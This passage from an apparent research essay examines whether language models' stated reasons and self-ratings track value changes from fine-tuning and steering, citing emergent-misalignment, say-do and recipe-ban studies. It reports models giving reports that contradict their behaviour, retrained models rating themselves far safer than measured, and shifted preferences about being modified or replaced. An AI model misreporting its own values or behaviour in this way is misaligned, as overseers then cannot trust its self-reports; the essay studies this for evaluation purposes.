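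The best evidence that a model's reports follow its values comes from an edit with very broad effects. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful well beyond trivia or code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they scored the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts for harmfulness and had the models rate themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. Across all 15 versions, the harmfulness scores and self-ratings had a rank correlation of .79, although the training data did not describe the models' character.

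If reports usually follow behavior this closely, an unchanged report is a reason to doubt that much has changed. However, a rating on a scale from good to evil is much less specific than a reason for choosing $850 over $600. A model could notice that it had become harmful in general and still be unable to explain a particular choice.

### Old considerations with new weights

A model's values can change a great deal without the model taking any new consideration into account. Before the edit, the payment model presumably gave some weight to both ready cash and the total sum. If the edit made the total sum count five times as much, the model's choices would change across many items and formats, but it would still act on the same two considerations. If asked for a reason, it might mention either one.

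An edit could also change a model's belief without changing its values. Suppose the training made the model treat promised payments as certain. It may care about financial security as much as before, but choose the later payment of $850 because it now seems as safe as the earlier one. Its old reason, "I want to be financially secure," would then still be true. To test this, a developer could tell the model that the later payment has a one-in-five chance of never arriving. A model that cared only about the average payout would still wait, since 80% of $850 is $680, which is more than the earlier payment. A model that cared about security might not.

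The first premise can be repaired by saying that a deep change alters either the considerations or how much each one counts. But this weakens the argument, because a one-sentence reason seldom shows how much each consideration counts, and it could stay the same even if that changed completely.

### Accurate choices with poor reports

The second premise has clearer counterexamples. Some of the models that Atkinson and colleagues trained made the right choices between new options, but their reports were less accurate than their choices or even contradicted them.

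In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found a similar gap with recipes. Agarwal had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar wherever they appeared, and fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes. A second version was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for leaving out those five ingredients. A third was rewarded for leaving them out when it described its own cooking and for including them when it described a chef's. Agarwal tested each version on 100 new dishes, some from cuisines rare in training.

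| Version of the model | Own ingredient list omits all five | Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids (out of 5) | Names a banned ingredient when asked what a chef would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 0.48 | 93% |
| Trained on the altered recipes | 90% | 0.16 | 36% |
| Rewarded for leaving the ingredients out | 92% | 0.07 | 14% |
| Rewarded according to whose cooking it described | 3% | 0.76 | 91% |

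The two successful edits carried over to new dishes, but they left the model worse at naming the ingredients it avoided than it had been before the edits. Agarwal calls the learned rule shallow because of the last column, not because of these poor reports. The edited models tended to leave out the ingredients even when describing what a chef would use, so they had learned to suppress certain words rather than to cook differently. That would also explain the poor reports, since a model that suppresses the word "garlic" would have trouble listing garlic as something it avoids. The reports failed because the edit had spread too far, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument assumes.

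A model's reports may also have been unreliable before anyone edited it. In *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,225 pairs of questions. The first question in each pair asks for an opinion or belief, such as whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The second describes a situation in which the choice depends on that opinion or belief, such as a camp counselor choosing between an obstacle course and a team challenge. GPT-4-Turbo's two answers matched on 76% of the pairs and Llama-2-7B-Chat's on 49%, which is about chance level. These models are old, but newer ones show gaps too. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial misalignment between models' stated values and their actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics, and some of the models that Kasat and colleagues tested gave lofty reasons for conventional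 choices.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to reverse either their opinions or their choices of action, and found that the other followed "poorly and unpredictably". Someone who accepts the argument could reply that the training was shallow and that the unchanged opinions were a sign of this, so the result does not refute the argument by itself. The scores from before training are harder to explain this way, because the models had not yet been edited.

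The third premise, that the reasons did not change, can appear true or false depending on how the developer asks about them. Agarwal's model could rarely list the ingredients it avoided, but its answers about what it would personally use in a dish predicted with 88% accuracy which of the five ingredients its recipe would leave out. Guessing from how often it left out each ingredient would have been 77% accurate. Atkinson and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, whose reports had lagged, gave much better ones when it could reason first. Asking "why" in only one wording is therefore not enough to establish that a model's reasons are unchanged.

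### Whether edits with lagging reasons generalize less

The argument would still hold despite all these exceptions if edits with lagging reasons generalized worse than other edits. No published experiment appears to have tested this. A test would take two edits that work equally well on the trained items, one with lagging reasons and one without, and compare how well they carry over to held-out choices.

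The closest evidence in favor comes from steering. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions from models' own gambling choices. These directions hardly changed how the models described themselves, and they also had little effect on a second gambling game, as the argument predicts. But none of the four directions built this way changed the self-descriptions much, so there was no similar direction with matching reports to compare them with. A direction built from choices in one game might have narrow effects regardless of how the model describes itself.

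Other results suggest that a change of values can carry over to new cases even when the model's stated reasons don't match it. Agarwal's model gave worse reports after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on recipes, but it avoided the ingredients in new dishes just as often. In Agarwal's main test, the model had to list ingredients, a slight change from the whole recipes used in training. The clerk models that Baines and colleagues trained on a few conflicting examples kept reciting the Charter, yet they still preferred cheap crews in new assignments. Both tests were close to the trained tasks, so neither result shows that the edits would hold up in very different ones.

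The models from Atkinson and colleagues' experiments would suit a proper test of this argument. Their 14-billion-parameter model reported its tastes much better when they trained only its first 10 to 20 layers than when they trained all 40. Researchers could match versions trained each way for accuracy on ordinary choices, then ask each to rate single condos from 0 to 10, pick the best of five, or write to an estate agent on Macbeth's behalf. If the versions that reported their tastes poorly also lost more of Macbeth's tastes in these new formats, the argument would have its first direct support. The choice of layers could itself affect both how well a model reports its tastes and how well it applies them in new formats, so the researchers would also want to compare good and poor reporters trained on the same layers.

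### How far a mismatch should move an estimate

Even if the premises hold only some of the time, a mismatch can be evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often it occurs after shallow changes than after deep ones. Suppose the old reasons remain after 70% of shallow changes and 35% of deep ones (all the figures in this example are invented). A mismatch is then twice as likely if the change is shallow. A developer who started with a 50% probability that the change was shallow should raise it to 67%. If earlier tests on new formats had already lowered that probability to 10%, the mismatch would raise it only to 18%.

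Most of the disagreement is about the 0.35. Someone who thinks that reasons nearly always follow values might put it at 0.05, and the same mismatch would then raise the probability that the change is shallow from 50% to 93%. The experiments with condos and recipes suggest that 0.05 is too low for many models, but they do not establish the right figure.

A pre-edit baseline helps because the 0.7 and 0.35 are averages over different kinds of model. Suppose that in half of all models, the reasons fitted the choices well before the edit, and the old reasons remain with probability 0.8 after a shallow change and 0.1 after a deep one. In the other half, the reasons never had much to do with the choices, and the probability is 0.6 after either change. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.35, but a developer who has tested the pre-edit model can use the probabilities for that kind of model instead.

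| What the developer knows | Mismatch if shallow | Mismatch if deep | Ratio | Probability of a shallow change, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the reasons did not change | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2 | 67% |
| Reasons fitted choices before the edit | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| Reasons did not fit choices before the edit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 50% |
| Mismatch in a separate conversation, where this model's reports are usually accurate | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 | 86% |
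| Mismatch in a separate conversation, where this model's reports are usually inaccurate | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 55% |

The baseline should cover items on which the model had a clear preference before the edit. Xu and colleagues found that base models often gave inconsistent answers because they assigned nearly equal probabilities to both options. When the probabilities are that close, a mismatch between the choice and the reason may be due to chance alone.

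When the question comes in a separate conversation, the model can't see its earlier choice, so a model with a shallow change has less to prompt it toward a new reason. The table therefore raises the chance of a mismatch after a shallow change to 0.9. But moving the question to another conversation can also remove the correlation between reports and choices in unedited models. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 unedited models how they intended to act in a task, then gave them the task in the same conversation or a new one. When the task came in a new conversation, the correlation between intentions and behavior fell from .47 to −.07 for resisting social pressure, but only from .67 to .53 for honesty about their own confidence.

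The models also differed greatly. Claude 4.5 Haiku's overall correlation fell from .75 to .65, while a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model's fell from .72 to −.14. A lagging report in a separate conversation would therefore be much stronger evidence about an edited Claude 4.5 Haiku than about an edited version of that Qwen model. On a test of implicit bias, the correlation was negative in both settings. The more firmly a model stated that it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. These models had not been edited, so the same mismatch in an edited model would not by itself show that the edit was shallow.

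### Matching reasons do not show a deep change

Matching reasons are often weak evidence that a change of values is deep, because a model that sees its own choice will usually find something to say for it, as people do in experiments on choice blindness. The edited payment model might therefore talk about the value of waiting even if the change was shallow. With the figures from the first row of the table, matching reasons have probability 0.65 after a deep change and 0.3 after a shallow one, so they would raise the probability of a deep change from 50% to 68%. That calculation assumes the reasons can fail to match, which is often unlikely.

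A developer may also have taught the reasons. If the training answers read "B, because the extra money is worth the wait", the edited model might repeat that sentence with probability 0.95 whether the change is deep or shallow, so hearing it would not alter the odds that the change is deep. New reasons are stronger evidence when the model was trained on choices alone, because the training data contained no reasons to repeat. Teaching a model what to say does not always work, though. Agarwal added 20 question-and-answer pairs to the training data, each listing all five banned ingredients, and the model got no better at naming them.

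In some experiments, models' descriptions of themselves changed more than their behavior did. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their trivia models on correct answers, average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Most of the gap came from the two smaller models, which described themselves as much safer than they were. Part of it may come from the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt and so picked up occasional lapses. Still, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining had removed nearly all the harmfulness. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap when models were prompted rather than retrained. Telling them to adopt an agreeable or self-controlled persona reliably changed their questionnaire answers but had limited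 effect on their behavior in tasks.

Steering can also produce agreement without a shared cause. When Kocielnik and colleagues added a direction that affected gambling to another that affected self-description, both outputs moved the same way in 91% of cases. The models gambled more and described themselves as bolder only because the researchers had steered each output separately. The team also built directions from written instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game, and these affected both outputs on their own. Much of their effect on gambling seems to have come from surface cues, such as a push toward larger numbers. After the researchers removed those cues, 32% of the effect remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the models' own choices. By this measure, the instruction-based directions were more superficial, even though they changed both gambling and self-description.

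A model's reasons can start to match its choices because the choices have become more ordinary. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes training models to predict their own behavior. On one test their self-reports became more accurate, but so did predictions based on the average behavior of other models, because the training had made the models more typical. An edit toward patience could have the same effect on the payment model, so that its stock remarks about the rewards of waiting would fit its choices better even if the remarks hadn't changed.

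### Patterns and what they suggest

Different mismatches call for different checks. The checks in the table are for a developer who has a pre-edit copy of the model and can test both versions on new choices.

| Pattern | What it favors | Rival explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging reason: takes the $850 and praises ready cash | A change that reached the trained choices and little else | A broad change that the model cannot put into words | Test choices in new formats and on diverging pairs |
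| Contradiction: takes the $850 and argues for the $600 | A narrow habit, such as printing a certain letter | Reasons that were just as unreliable before the edit | Ask the pre-edit model for reasons on the same items, and swap the letters |
| Bent principle: claims that "money soonest" favors the $850 | A strong new preference that the old principle does not restrain | A sincere reading of a vague principle | Ask in a separate conversation what the principle recommends, with nothing to choose |
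| Item-specific reasons: a new reason for each choice | No single value behind the choices | Several values with steady weights | Add a one-off reason to other items and see whether the choices follow it |
| Full agreement: takes the $850 and cites the larger sum each time | A new value behind both choices and reasons | Rationalization, or reasons learned in training | Have the pre-edit model explain the same choices, and test diverging pairs |

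When a model bends a principle to fit its trained choice, that is some evidence that the change of values is not shallow. The models that Howe and Carroll trained often kept choosing as before when a prompt told them to do the opposite. Their preference had carried over to a kind of prompt that was not in the training data, where a shallow habit might have given way. A developer who treated every mismatch as a sign of a shallow edit would therefore draw the wrong conclusion in this case.

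Of the checks in the table, diverging pairs and new formats test directly whether the edit carries over, even if the model gives no reasons. Ashkinaze and colleagues, for instance, used choices alone to separate values from surface features. Explanations that pass a test of simulatability gain can suggest which pairs to try, but the choices still have to confirm the explanations.

### Reasons as part of a model's values

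Someone might hold that the reasons a model gives for an option are part of what it values, and not only evidence of its values. On this view, to value patience is to choose later payments, recommend them to others, object when someone squanders their savings and mention the future when asked why. None of these tendencies is the real value that produces the others. A payment model that waits for the $850 but still praises ready cash has changed its choices but not its stated reasons, so the mismatch is a partial change of values and not a sign of a hidden failure.

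This view has some support. Forced choices are not obviously a model's true values, since they vary with context and, in Zhou and Ackerman's tests, did not affect how well models wrote. A model's description of itself can also influence what it chooses. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on statements about what they are, which included no preferences or goals, changed their preferences about being modified, replaced or copied. However, the paper measured those preferences through hypothetical choices, and its result shows that self-descriptions can cause a model's preferences, but not that self-descriptions are part of them.

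The view works better for judgments, such as "Ready cash is worth more than a promise", than for descriptions of how a choice came about. A description like "I gave floor area a weight of −30" can be false. Singh and colleagues mention an account of self-knowledge on which people answer the question "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. If a model answers questions about its values in a similar way, then when it praises ready cash it is weighing cash against promises again rather than looking up a record of past choices, and the result is as much its own as the letter it printed. The inverted reports from the smaller Qwen3 models are harder to treat this way, because those models were reporting numbers for a fictional character, and it would be odd to conclude that they partly valued the opposite of what they chose.

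Rationalization is a more serious difficulty. If a model praises either waiting or ready cash depending on which choice it sees, then counting every such remark as a value would give it nearly all values at once. A defender of the view could count only judgments that the model repeats across separate conversations and wordings. Even then, the steering results are a problem for the view, because directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed what models wrote about themselves but did not change their gambling. A tendency with so little connection to action is at most a small part of valuing risk.

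Whichever view is right, a mismatch does not show that the edited choices will fail on new items. But what a developer should do next depends on the view. If lagging reasons are only a symptom, the developer can test the choices more widely and ignore the reasons once the choices pass. If the reasons are part of the model's values, the developer still has to correct them after the choices pass. This matters because people act on the reasons a model gives. A user who asks the payment model about savings may be told that ready cash matters most and spend accordingly, even though the model itself would have waited.

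*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, proposes rewarding a model when the traits it declares match its behavior. That reward could complete a partial change by making the payment model's reasons match its new choices. But the model could get the same reward by keeping its old reasons and going back to the $600, so the developer would have to hold the choices fixed while training the reasons.
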